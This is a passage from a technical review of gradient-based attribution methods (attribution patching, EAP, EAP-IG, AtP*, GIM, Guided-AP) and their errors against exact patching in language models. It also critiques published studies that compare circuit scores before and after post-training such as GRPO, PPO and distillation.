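Attribution patching and EAP estimate the result of exact patching, and training can change how accurate the estimate is. Attention shows how. A head gives every earlier position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Suppose a Name Mover has only two positions to choose from, "Mary" and "John", and scores "Mary" higher by a gap $g$. The share of its attention that goes to "Mary" is then

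$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 4, "Mary" gets 98.2% of the attention. If patching an S-Inhibition head reverses the gap to −4, the share falls to 1.8%, a drop of 0.964. A first-order estimate multiplies the slope of the curve at the starting point, $A(1-A) = 0.0177$, by the change of 8 in the gap. This gives a drop of only 0.141, because the curve is almost flat when nearly all the attention is on one position.

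Now suppose fine-tuning sharpens the attention, so that the gap is 8 and the patch reverses it to −8. The true drop rises to 0.999, but the slope at the starting point is now 0.0003, so the estimate falls to 0.005. If moving all the attention from "Mary" to "John" lowers the logit difference by 3, exact patching gives the S-Inhibition head an effect of 2.89 before fine-tuning and 3.00 after it. Attribution patching gives 0.42 and 0.02. A researcher using only these estimates would conclude that the head had lost 96% of its importance, although its effect had grown slightly. Using the logit difference instead of log probability avoids saturation at the output, but not this saturation, which happens inside the model.

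Kramár and colleagues found signs of the problem in Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores, and patching them changed the attention weights a lot. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For the Name Mover's query, it would give the right drop in attention for either gap. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

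AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. It runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the neurons this recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. Taking absolute values discards the sign, and Kramár and colleagues tested only whether the right components ranked highest. They give no evidence on how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones, which a before-and-after comparison requires. AtP\* also did notably worse on two-name prompts when they patched normal activations into the counterfactual run, and they could not explain why.

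### The part that a first-order estimate leaves out

A more general account of the error comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it, and $M$ the output metric. The exact effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\hat\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi$$

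The first term, $\hat\Delta$, is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The quadratic term is the part of the effect that comes from curvature at the starting point, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the way, $\Phi$ is no larger than $L_3|\delta|^3/6$. Doubling the patch doubles the estimate, quadruples the quadratic term, and multiplies the bound on $\Phi$ by eight.

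The full Hessian would be enormous, but the quadratic term requires only the product $H\delta$. A researcher can get this product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating again. The Hessian-vector correction adds half of $\delta^\top H \delta$ to the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

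The same product gives a warning signal, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The score compares the largest neglected term with the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

When a patch is too large for one correction, the multi-step version divides it into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and quadratic term at the start of each. This reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$, so five steps reduce the bound 25-fold.

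In the attention example, the reliability score is 3.9 for a gap of 4 and 8.0 for a gap of 8, so it flags both estimates, but correcting them is harder. The table shows the estimated drop in attention to "Mary". The last row uses the average slope over five points between the two gaps, which is a simple form of integrated gradients.

| Method | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.964 | 0.999 |
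| First-order estimate | 0.141 | 0.005 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.686 | 0.048 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.979 | 0.949 |
| Slope averaged over five points | 0.957 | 0.947 |

The one-step correction recovers most of the effect in the first checkpoint but almost none in the second, where the curve is nearly flat and its curvature is also close to zero. The five-step methods come within about 5% of the true value for both gaps, but their errors are as large as the difference between the checkpoints, so they give a small decrease instead of the actual small increase. An estimate that is accurate enough to find the important heads in one checkpoint can therefore still get the direction of a change between checkpoints wrong.

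To find where the curvature comes from, Zhang and Wang also compared the curvature of each MLP neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole route from the neuron to the output, in three families of models. The route's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The error in a component's score can therefore differ between checkpoints even when fine-tuning has changed only later layers.

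### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching on 14 model-task combinations, using the log probability of the correct next token. The tasks were the two-name prompts, factual completions, and "greater-than" prompts. An example of the last is "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. They swapped names in the two-name prompts and replaced one early token with a random one in the others.

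Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. The table gives this error for eight of the combinations.

| Model | Task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Gradient averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | – | – |
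| GPT-2 Small | Two names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M | Two names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 Small | Greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

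The first-order error ranged from 7.41% to 68.65%. The lowest figure, for Gemma, may be unrepresentative because the task requires patching a single-token number and Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. The next lowest was 14.80%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on two names.

Gradient estimates for the same model can be accurate on one task and inaccurate on another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on two-name and greater-than prompts and 53% on factual ones. The error also depends on the type of counterfactual. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error over all heads was 7.4% with a random token, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zeros.

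The one-step correction failed most clearly on Pythia-410M with two-name prompts, where it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the quadratic term overshoots. Dividing the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18.03%, slightly below the error without the correction.

The factual prompts raise a different difficulty. On all five models tested with them, between 77% and 94% of the error remained after the five-step correction. Averaging the gradient did no better on the three where Zhang and Wang tried it. Yet averaging one head's gradient along its own path must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, because

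$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt$$

Using more points didn't help on Pythia-410M's two-name prompts either, where the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Two methods that should both converge on the right answer give scores close to each other but not to those from exact patching. Part of the measured error may therefore come from a difference between the exact and gradient calculations, such as numerical precision or the positions patched, rather than from curvature. The 68.65% reflects a real difference between two sets of scores, but it probably doesn't measure only the error from the first-order approximation.

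Most heads have much smaller errors than these top five. The median error over all heads was between 4% and 7% in the four models where Zhang and Wang report it. In Pythia-410M, the median was about 35% for MLP neurons patched before their activation function and 45% for the residual stream. These results agree with Nanda's expectation that small components are easier to approximate, but the low median for heads is of limited use to a researcher studying the few that matter most.

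One of those heads is L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, part of the known two-name circuit. It ranked 7th of 144 by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a list of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. Its true effect was 0.765, 4.4 times the estimate of 0.174. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and moved the head up to 12th, which would put it on the list.

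L4H11 had a reliability score of 1.32, well above the recommended threshold of 0.3. Across 3,600 tests of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of the components, but only 36% of those had errors that large. Together, these figures imply that about 16% of all the components did. In another analysis of the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7%. A high score is a useful prompt to run exact patching, but a low score is weak evidence that two checkpoints' estimates are equally accurate.

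*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for directional perturbations, one type of change to the input, but exact patching gave a negative effect. For the other types, attribution patching increasingly underestimated effects in later layers.

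Even a perfect correlation between gradient estimates and exact patching results would not make the estimates comparable between checkpoints, because correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose every head has the same true effect in the base and fine-tuned models, but the estimates equal the true effects in the base model and are half as large in the fine-tuned one. The correlation is 1 in both models, but every head appears to have lost half its effect.

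### Removing or freezing normalization

Normalization is a plausible cause of these errors. It cancels changes in the residual stream's length, so its gradient is zero for a patch that points along the stream. Baroni and colleagues tested how much this matters with the same three versions of GPT-2 Small that they used for DLA. On 480 two-name prompts, they patched the whole residual stream before each layer, a setting where attribution patching usually does badly.

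For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all positions and compared the ordinary fine-tuned model with the one without normalization. On a scale where positive numbers mean smaller errors without normalization, the average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the 12 layers were independent, the average would be about one standard error below zero, so there is no sign of an improvement. Removing normalization had eliminated the error of DLA, but it had no measurable effect on the error of attribution patching. They conclude that this error probably comes from the model's other nonlinear parts.

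Kramár and colleagues had earlier analysed Nanda's milder remedy, which treats the normalization scale as a constant when computing gradients. They used a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the original vector has length 1. If the patch replaces it with a perpendicular vector of length 1, freezing the scale gives the exact output, while the ordinary gradient estimate misses by a distance of 1. If the patch instead lengthens the original vector by 10%, the true output doesn't change, so the ordinary estimate is right and freezing the scale gives an error of 0.1.

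Freezing generally helped when the two vectors had the same length or, apart from some unusual cases, when the angle between them was more than 60 degrees. It often hurt when the vectors were close together. Kramár and colleagues therefore expected freezing to be useful for patches to the whole residual stream, but not for patches to single heads and neurons, which change the stream only a little.

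The experiment by Baroni and colleagues patched the whole stream and found no benefit, but it doesn't refute this prediction. Freezing the scale changes only the estimate, whereas removing normalization and retraining changes the model and therefore its exact effects. The toy model also has no attention or MLPs, whose errors could easily be larger than normalization's. And when two prompts differ only in their names, the streams at most positions may be so similar that freezing would not help. A direct test would be to freeze the scale in an unchanged model and compare the estimates with and without freezing against exact patching.

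### Averaging gradients and changing the backward pass

EAP-IG addresses flat regions by sampling the gradient at several places. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced it, points out that a component whose gradient is zero on the original prompt gets a score of zero from EAP, even if its activation changes a great deal and its gradient is large on the counterfactual prompt. Somewhere between the two prompts the gradient must be non-zero if the component matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score for a component as

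$$\hat I^{\,\mathrm{IG}}_c = \big(o_c(x') - o_c(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial o_c}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. The model runs on $m$ blends of the two. This also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient is zero only at the unmodified prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the choice suits circuit research, where researchers often judge a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model.

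Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so the gradient for one head at any point also reflects the changes in the other heads. Using more points therefore doesn't make the score converge on the exact effect of patching that head alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes a version that blends activations instead of inputs, which requires a separate set of runs for each layer. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the two activations with a path determined by the gradients, to avoid flat regions. This path may differ between checkpoints, which is a drawback when comparing them.

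Most tests of EAP-IG evaluate whole circuits. Zhang and Wang used two MIB measures, one for how much of the model's performance the selected connections recover and one for how far the circuit departs from the full model's behaviour. EAP-IG beat EAP on recovery in all six combinations of model and task. On the two-name prompts, for example, it raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's recovery score from 0.27 to 1.64. But it did worse than EAP on the departure measure in all three tests with Gemma-2-2B. These results favour EAP-IG for choosing connections in one model, but they don't show whether the score of any single connection is accurate.

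*RelP* (2025) changes the backward pass itself, replacing gradients with coefficients from rules for passing relevance back through each layer. Its scores correlated better with exact patching than attribution patching scores did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The test used 100 two-name prompts and eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Correlation, again, cannot detect a difference in scale between checkpoints.

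GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), targets attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to two positions that carry the same information. Lowering the score of one moves attention to the other, so the head's output barely changes and the gradient is near zero, even though the information is important. GIM computes the softmax gradient at an adjusted temperature, freezes the normalization scale and normalizes the gradients. Each change improved its results on circuits.

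Zhang and Wang's results for GIM depend on which heads they count. In a comparison on 20 prompts, they measured the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% |
| GIM | 2.6% |
| Second-order correction, one step | 1.0% |

On the five most important heads, however, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Small on two-name prompts, its error was 54.71%, against 18.07% for attribution patching. GIM is designed to measure something other than the local slope, so a mismatch with single-head patching doesn't make it a bad way to find circuits. But a change in a head's GIM score doesn't necessarily mean that the head's patching effect has changed.

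### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed estimating attribution patching's error from a sample of components. The method, Guided-AP, relies on the finding that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. It exactly patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error, and adds this to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

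One test of Guided-AP used the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. It allowed 256 exact measurements, 64 of them for the representative sample. Guided-AP reduced the error by 17% on two-name prompts, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the largest estimates alone. When the median was calculated from the largest estimates instead of the representative sample, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

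They also timed several other methods on 30 groups of two-name prompts. The error here is the sum of absolute errors over all neurons in a layer, divided by the sum of absolute effects. The second-order and averaging methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
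| AtP\* with exact checks | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Gradient averaged over four points | 1.313% | 73.76 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Two of the corrections make little sense because they take longer than exact patching. Five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336. Averaging gradients one head at a time is also slower. Zhang and Wang estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because 1,024 heads with ten points each require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

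The second-order correction takes little compute only if one calculation covers all the heads. But when $\delta$ contains the changes to every head, each head's share of $\delta^\top H\delta$ also includes its interactions with all the others. Zhang and colleagues measured these interactions for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on two-name prompts. For the median head, their combined size was 77 times that of the head's own curvature. Correcting the heads separately avoids these interactions, but on that model one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

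Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, which allows a different kind of correction. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, calculated each head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in one of the two models tested and 79% in the other. But on the two-name task, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably because the measurements overrepresented prompts on which a head's estimate was large. It had no established benefit for subject-verb agreement.

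When Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's effect over prompts, the remaining errors mostly had the same sign across heads. The absolute value of the mean error was 81% to 96% of the mean absolute error. Using more prompts would shrink random errors towards zero, but these errors are largely systematic, so a researcher comparing checkpoints can average over thousands of prompts and still get a precise but wrong number.

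### When the error differs between checkpoints

Write $E$ for the exact effect minus the estimate. For checkpoints A and B,

$$\hat\Delta_B - \hat\Delta_A = (\Delta_B - \Delta_A) - (E_B - E_A)$$

The error cancels if it is the same in both checkpoints. Otherwise, the apparent change in the head's score includes the change in the error. Suppose L4H11's true effect stays at 0.765 after fine-tuning, but the route from the head to the output becomes more nearly linear, so that the estimate is too small by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.4. The estimate doubles from 0.174 to 0.348, and the head seems twice as important as before. The same problem affects any before-and-after study that relies on EAP without exact checks.

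No published study appears to have measured the error in gradient estimates for attention heads in both a base model and its fine-tuned version. The closest is an experiment by Baroni and colleagues, who plot estimated and exact effects for the original and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and describe the results as very similar across layers. But they give no figure for the difference between the two models, they patched the residual stream rather than individual heads, and the fine-tuning was mild.

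Indirect evidence suggests that the error in gradient estimates differs between checkpoints. The error varies widely between tasks within one model, and it depends on the sharpness of attention and the curvature of later layers, both of which training can alter. Estimates from the same prompts may still be accurate enough when a head's score changes several-fold and its patches stay small. For a change of 20% or 50%, the measured errors are too large to assume that they cancel between checkpoints.

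For attention heads, researchers can often avoid the question by using exact patching. On one task with Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements in 14 seconds on an H100 GPU. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads on 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes per checkpoint. It would take much longer with longer prompts, separate scores for each position, or patching of the connections between heads, which far outnumber the heads. In those cases, researchers can exactly patch the same subset of components in both checkpoints and compare the errors in the gradient estimates. The subset should include a random sample as well as the highest-scoring components from each checkpoint, because a component whose attention is saturated in both could be missing from both lists.

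## Published comparisons of scores before and after post-training

Several studies have used gradient-based scores to describe what training changes inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens the signals between a model's components. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) concludes that training for reasoning creates new specialized attention heads. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that fine-tuning on arithmetic changes connections more than components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through pre-training.

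All four studies score connections with EAP or EAP-IG, so a change in the gradient estimate's error could contribute to any of their findings. Their designs otherwise have little in common.

| Study | Output metric | Baseline | Text | Connections that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hao and colleagues | Loss on the checkpoint's own answer | Zero | Differs between checkpoints | All |
| Park and colleagues | KL divergence | The other model's answer | Original and counterfactual swap roles | Top 5,000, then a cut-off of 0.1 |
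| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Loss | An altered problem | Same for all checkpoints | Top 5% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Logit or probability difference | An altered prompt | Same for all checkpoints | Fewest that recover 80% of performance |

### Reinforcement learning and the average score

Zhang, Hao and colleagues treat each attention layer and each MLP as one unit, so their results don't concern individual heads. They use EAP with a baseline of zero, so each score estimates how much the loss would rise without the connection from $u$ to $v$:

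$$W_{u \to v} = -\,o_u \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss over the first part of an answer that the checkpoint wrote itself. Their "activation intensity" is the mean absolute score over $n$ questions and $N$ connections:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{u \to v}\big|W^{(k)}_{u \to v}\big|$$

A second metric, the kurtosis of the scores, is high when a few connections have extreme scores and the rest are close to the average. A third metric, "information complexity", is the entropy of a histogram of the absolute scores.

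The comparison covers four pairs of public models, each with about 7 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for the longest stretch of text that fitted in memory. Intensities are in ten-thousandths.

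| Starting checkpoint | Further training | Intensity before | Intensity after | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 5.64 | 6.02 | 303 | 189 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | PPO | 3.58 | 4.05 | 285 | 220 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 4.51 | 5.59 | 1,270 | 920 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | DPO | 4.39 | 4.21 | 849 | 761 |

Across all three datasets and up to four text lengths, intensity rose in 26 of 30 comparisons for the online methods, and kurtosis fell in 27. After DPO, kurtosis fell in every comparison, but intensity changed by no more than about 5%.

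The design rules out several confounds. Zhang, Hao and colleagues kept only questions that both checkpoints answered correctly, so a higher success rate can't have changed the average by itself. They also required the two answers to have similar lengths. They scored at most half the average answer length and dropped every answer shorter than that maximum, so both checkpoints contributed the same number of tokens. Because they took the gradient at the residual stream, uniform growth of the stream cancels out. They scored whole layers, so moving a constant from one head to another in the same layer has no effect.

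Each checkpoint was scored on its own answers, so a difference in intensity could come from the weights, the wording, or both. Scoring each checkpoint on the other's answers as well would separate the two effects.

Using a model's own text also gives the score an odd property. Let $g$ be a factor that multiplies one connection, and suppose the model samples each token $s$ with its own probability $p_s$. The average effect of $g$ on the log probability of the sampled token is then

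$$\sum_s p_s\,\frac{\partial \log p_s}{\partial g} = \sum_s \frac{\partial p_s}{\partial g} = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. Weakening the connection makes some sampled tokens less likely and others more likely, and to first order these effects cancel on average, however important the connection is. The absolute score on one answer then measures how strongly the connection affects the particular tokens that the model happened to draw. If the model instead samples at a lower temperature or always picks its top token, the cancellation is no longer exact.

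The results for different text lengths fit this account. For DeepSeek-Math before GRPO, intensity on MATH was about a quarter as high on the longest stretch of text as on the shortest, and the longest was about 17 times as long. Averaging independent random contributions over 17 times as much text would shrink their typical size by a factor of about four, the square root of 17. This is only suggestive, because the opening of an answer may differ from the rest in other ways.

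The model's confidence also affects intensity, though probably not in the direction that would explain the finding. For example, if two possible tokens have a logit difference of 2 and a connection contributes 1 of that difference, the average absolute score is 0.21 when the model samples from its own probabilities. Doubling all the logits lowers the score to 0.07, because the model now assigns nearly all the probability to one token. If reinforcement learning made these models more confident, as it often does, this would tend to hide a rise in intensity. If it made them less confident on these particular answers, that could produce a rise. Reporting the average loss on each checkpoint's text would help to distinguish these cases.

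Mistral's results show that the score can vary greatly with the length of the text, even when the weights are the same. Before PPO, its intensity on MATH was about 700 times lower on the shortest stretch of text than on the next shortest. Answers that nearly always open with the same words would produce such a difference, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the model assigns the next token a probability near 1. PPO raised the intensity on the shortest stretch almost fourfold. This was the largest relative increase on MATH, but it is probably the least informative about how the model solves problems.

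A uniform rescaling of the scores can't explain the fall in kurtosis from 303 to 189, because multiplying every score by the same number changes intensity but not kurtosis. A uniform rescaling of the logits might change kurtosis somewhat, because with this loss it gives some tokens more weight than others. Kurtosis also depends on the text used. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before any further training, kurtosis on MATH was 678 on one stretch of text and 1,270 on a longer one, a bigger difference than reinforcement learning made.

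Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that online training explores more varied solutions and so activates little-used connections. To test whether this helps the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems at two sampling temperatures. At 0.6, intensity rose clearly in the middle of training and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, intensity rose less and accuracy levelled off at around 36.5%. They take this as support for a causal link between intensity and accuracy. However, the training temperature affects everything the model learns, including its wording and confidence, so intensity and accuracy could rise together even if neither influenced the other.

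### A replication and the difference between activation and control

In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Tan, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on models they had trained themselves. They applied GRPO to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in four ways, with or without a penalty for moving away from the base model and with or without their own new regularizer. They then computed the three metrics on mathematics, code and logic problems that both the base model and the trained model had solved.

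Intensity rose and kurtosis fell in all 12 combinations of model and subject. After plain GRPO, intensity on mathematics rose 73%, from 0.00098 to 0.00170, and kurtosis fell from 359 to 198. This increase is much larger than the 7% for DeepSeek-Math, perhaps because these models started from a base model that had not been fine-tuned.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues found that information complexity generally increased, but here it fell below the base model's figure in nine of the 12 cases. On code, it dropped from 0.255 to 0.015 after plain GRPO but was 0.270 with the regularizer added, although both models had improved. An entropy close to zero means that almost all the scores fell in one histogram bin. If the bins extend to the largest score, one extreme connection alone could cause this.

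The replication shows that the first two results extend beyond a few public models, but it is weaker evidence about their cause. The 12 cases share one base model and the same kind of score, so if something other than the weights raised intensity in the first study, it could have done so here too. The logic results also come from only 19 to 23 problems.

Tan and colleagues argue that strong activation doesn't imply control over the answer. They measure control by multiplying a component's output by a factor $g_k$ and calculating how this changes $\ell$, the log-likelihood of a correct answer:

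$$C_k = \frac{1}{\ell}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g_k}\bigg|_{g_k = 1}$$

A component can have high activation but no control if it writes a long vector at right angles to every direction that affects the answer. The argument is right about activation as Tan and colleagues use the term, to mean the length of a component's output. But "activation intensity" multiplies the output by a gradient, so this component would score zero on intensity as well. The derivative in $C_k$ is itself an attribution score for the component's whole output, with a zero baseline.

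A stronger objection to intensity is that it averages absolute values, so an output that a later layer cancels still adds to it. A rise in intensity could therefore reflect more useful signalling, more cancellation, or both.

Dividing by $\ell$ could create a confound, because training can change $\ell$ without changing the component's effect. Tan and colleagues checked for this when they compared models trained with and without their regularizer. For the subject that had dominated the control scores, $\ell$ was 12.5% larger in magnitude with the regularizer, which alone would shrink the scores by 11%. The overall size of the scores fell by 63%, so most of the change came from the components' effects.

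### New heads found by keeping the top connections

Park and colleagues ask which heads appear in a model's reasoning circuit after training. Much of their work uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They score its connections with EAP-IG, keep the 5,000 highest, and simplify the circuit with a cut-off of 0.1. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

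On problems from the AIME'24 mathematics competition, the original model's circuit contained 56 heads. Distillation from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added 32 heads, supervised fine-tuning added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. Most of the heads that appeared during supervised fine-tuning stayed in the circuit. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

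Differences in the input text seriously confound this comparison. For the original model, Park and colleagues used an answer in that model's own style ("To determine the molecular ...") as the original input and one in the reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem ...") as the counterfactual. For the reasoning model, they swapped the two.

Park and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the output on the original input, so swapping the inputs also changes the metric. This could change which heads score highest even in a model that had no further training. With a fixed metric such as a logit difference, the swap would change only the sign of each score, because EAP-IG would average the gradient over the same blends of the two inputs. Building both versions of the circuit for both checkpoints would show how much the swap matters.

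In another experiment in the same study, changing only the prompt changed the number of heads in the circuit. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, depending on how the prompt ends. The circuit contained many more heads with reasoning switched off. Park and colleagues interpret the extra heads as compensation for the missing reasoning. The model's weights are the same in both modes, so a head's appearance in a circuit is not by itself evidence that training changed the head.

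The cut-off can also count a small change and miss a large one. By this definition, a head is new if its strongest connection rises from 0.09 before training to 0.11 after it, but not if it rises from 0.11 to 0.50. If the cut-off applies to the raw scores, a uniform rescaling would also make heads appear or disappear. A supplementary analysis uses a symmetric change index instead of a yes-or-no definition and picks out broadly similar heads, but it starts from the same texts and the same filtered circuits.

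Some of the turnover during GRPO could also come from heads with scores close to the cut-off, since a small fluctuation in score would move them in or out of the circuit. Rebuilding the circuit for a single checkpoint from different problems would show how much turnover to expect without training. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning could also be due to the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than in the main GRPO run. Park and colleagues also ran GRPO at half the supervised rate, but they draw no separate conclusion from that run.

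In addition to computing attribution scores, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero in two distilled models and tested the models again. This check is important because removing a head that matters should affect the answers, whatever score first identified it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME'24 and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME'24 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME'24 | 7B, AMC |
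|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia-question circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Removing the new heads lowered the AIME'24 score from 30.0 to 26.6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it from 40.0 to 53.3 in the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to one problem lost and four gained. With one attempt per problem, a score in this range has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. Averaging over several attempts, as Park and colleagues say they did, would reduce that error. Even so, the results give little evidence that the new heads are necessary for reasoning in the larger model.

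The comparison groups also make the smaller model's result less clear. Removing heads from the original model's circuit lowered the AMC score more than removing the new heads did, and removing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero. Zeroing a few heads can evidently break a small model completely, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the heads had a special role in reasoning.

Zeroing a head also removes any constant output that later layers rely on, which may account for part of the damage. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and present zeroing as a deliberately severe test. In a pilot on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they replaced the outputs of five heads at a time with their averages instead of zeros. The AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they replaced the outputs of the new heads or the original model's heads, so the test did not distinguish the two groups.

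Removing the distilled models' reasoning heads also lowered the original models' scores on AIME'24, although these heads should have mattered less there. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 13.3 to 9.01, close to the 8.33 it scored without heads from its own circuit. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 13.3 to 6.67 without the reasoning heads but rose to 23.3 without heads from its own circuit. A head's absence from a circuit is therefore poor evidence that it does nothing.

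Changing the strength of heads gave similarly mixed results. Park and colleagues identified heads that had emerged under GRPO, then changed the strength of those heads in the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. Amplifying them by 30% raised the model's MATH score from 56.0 to 60.2, and halving their strength raised it to 63.0. Both changes lowered the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 3.33. These results show that the heads influence the output, but not whether strengthening them helps or hurts.

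### Connections that enter and leave during fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as addition and finding the next term of a sequence. They avoided the confound of changing text by building circuits at successive checkpoints from the same held-out problems. The counterfactual for each problem was a fixed alteration, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. They repeated the analysis on two larger models.

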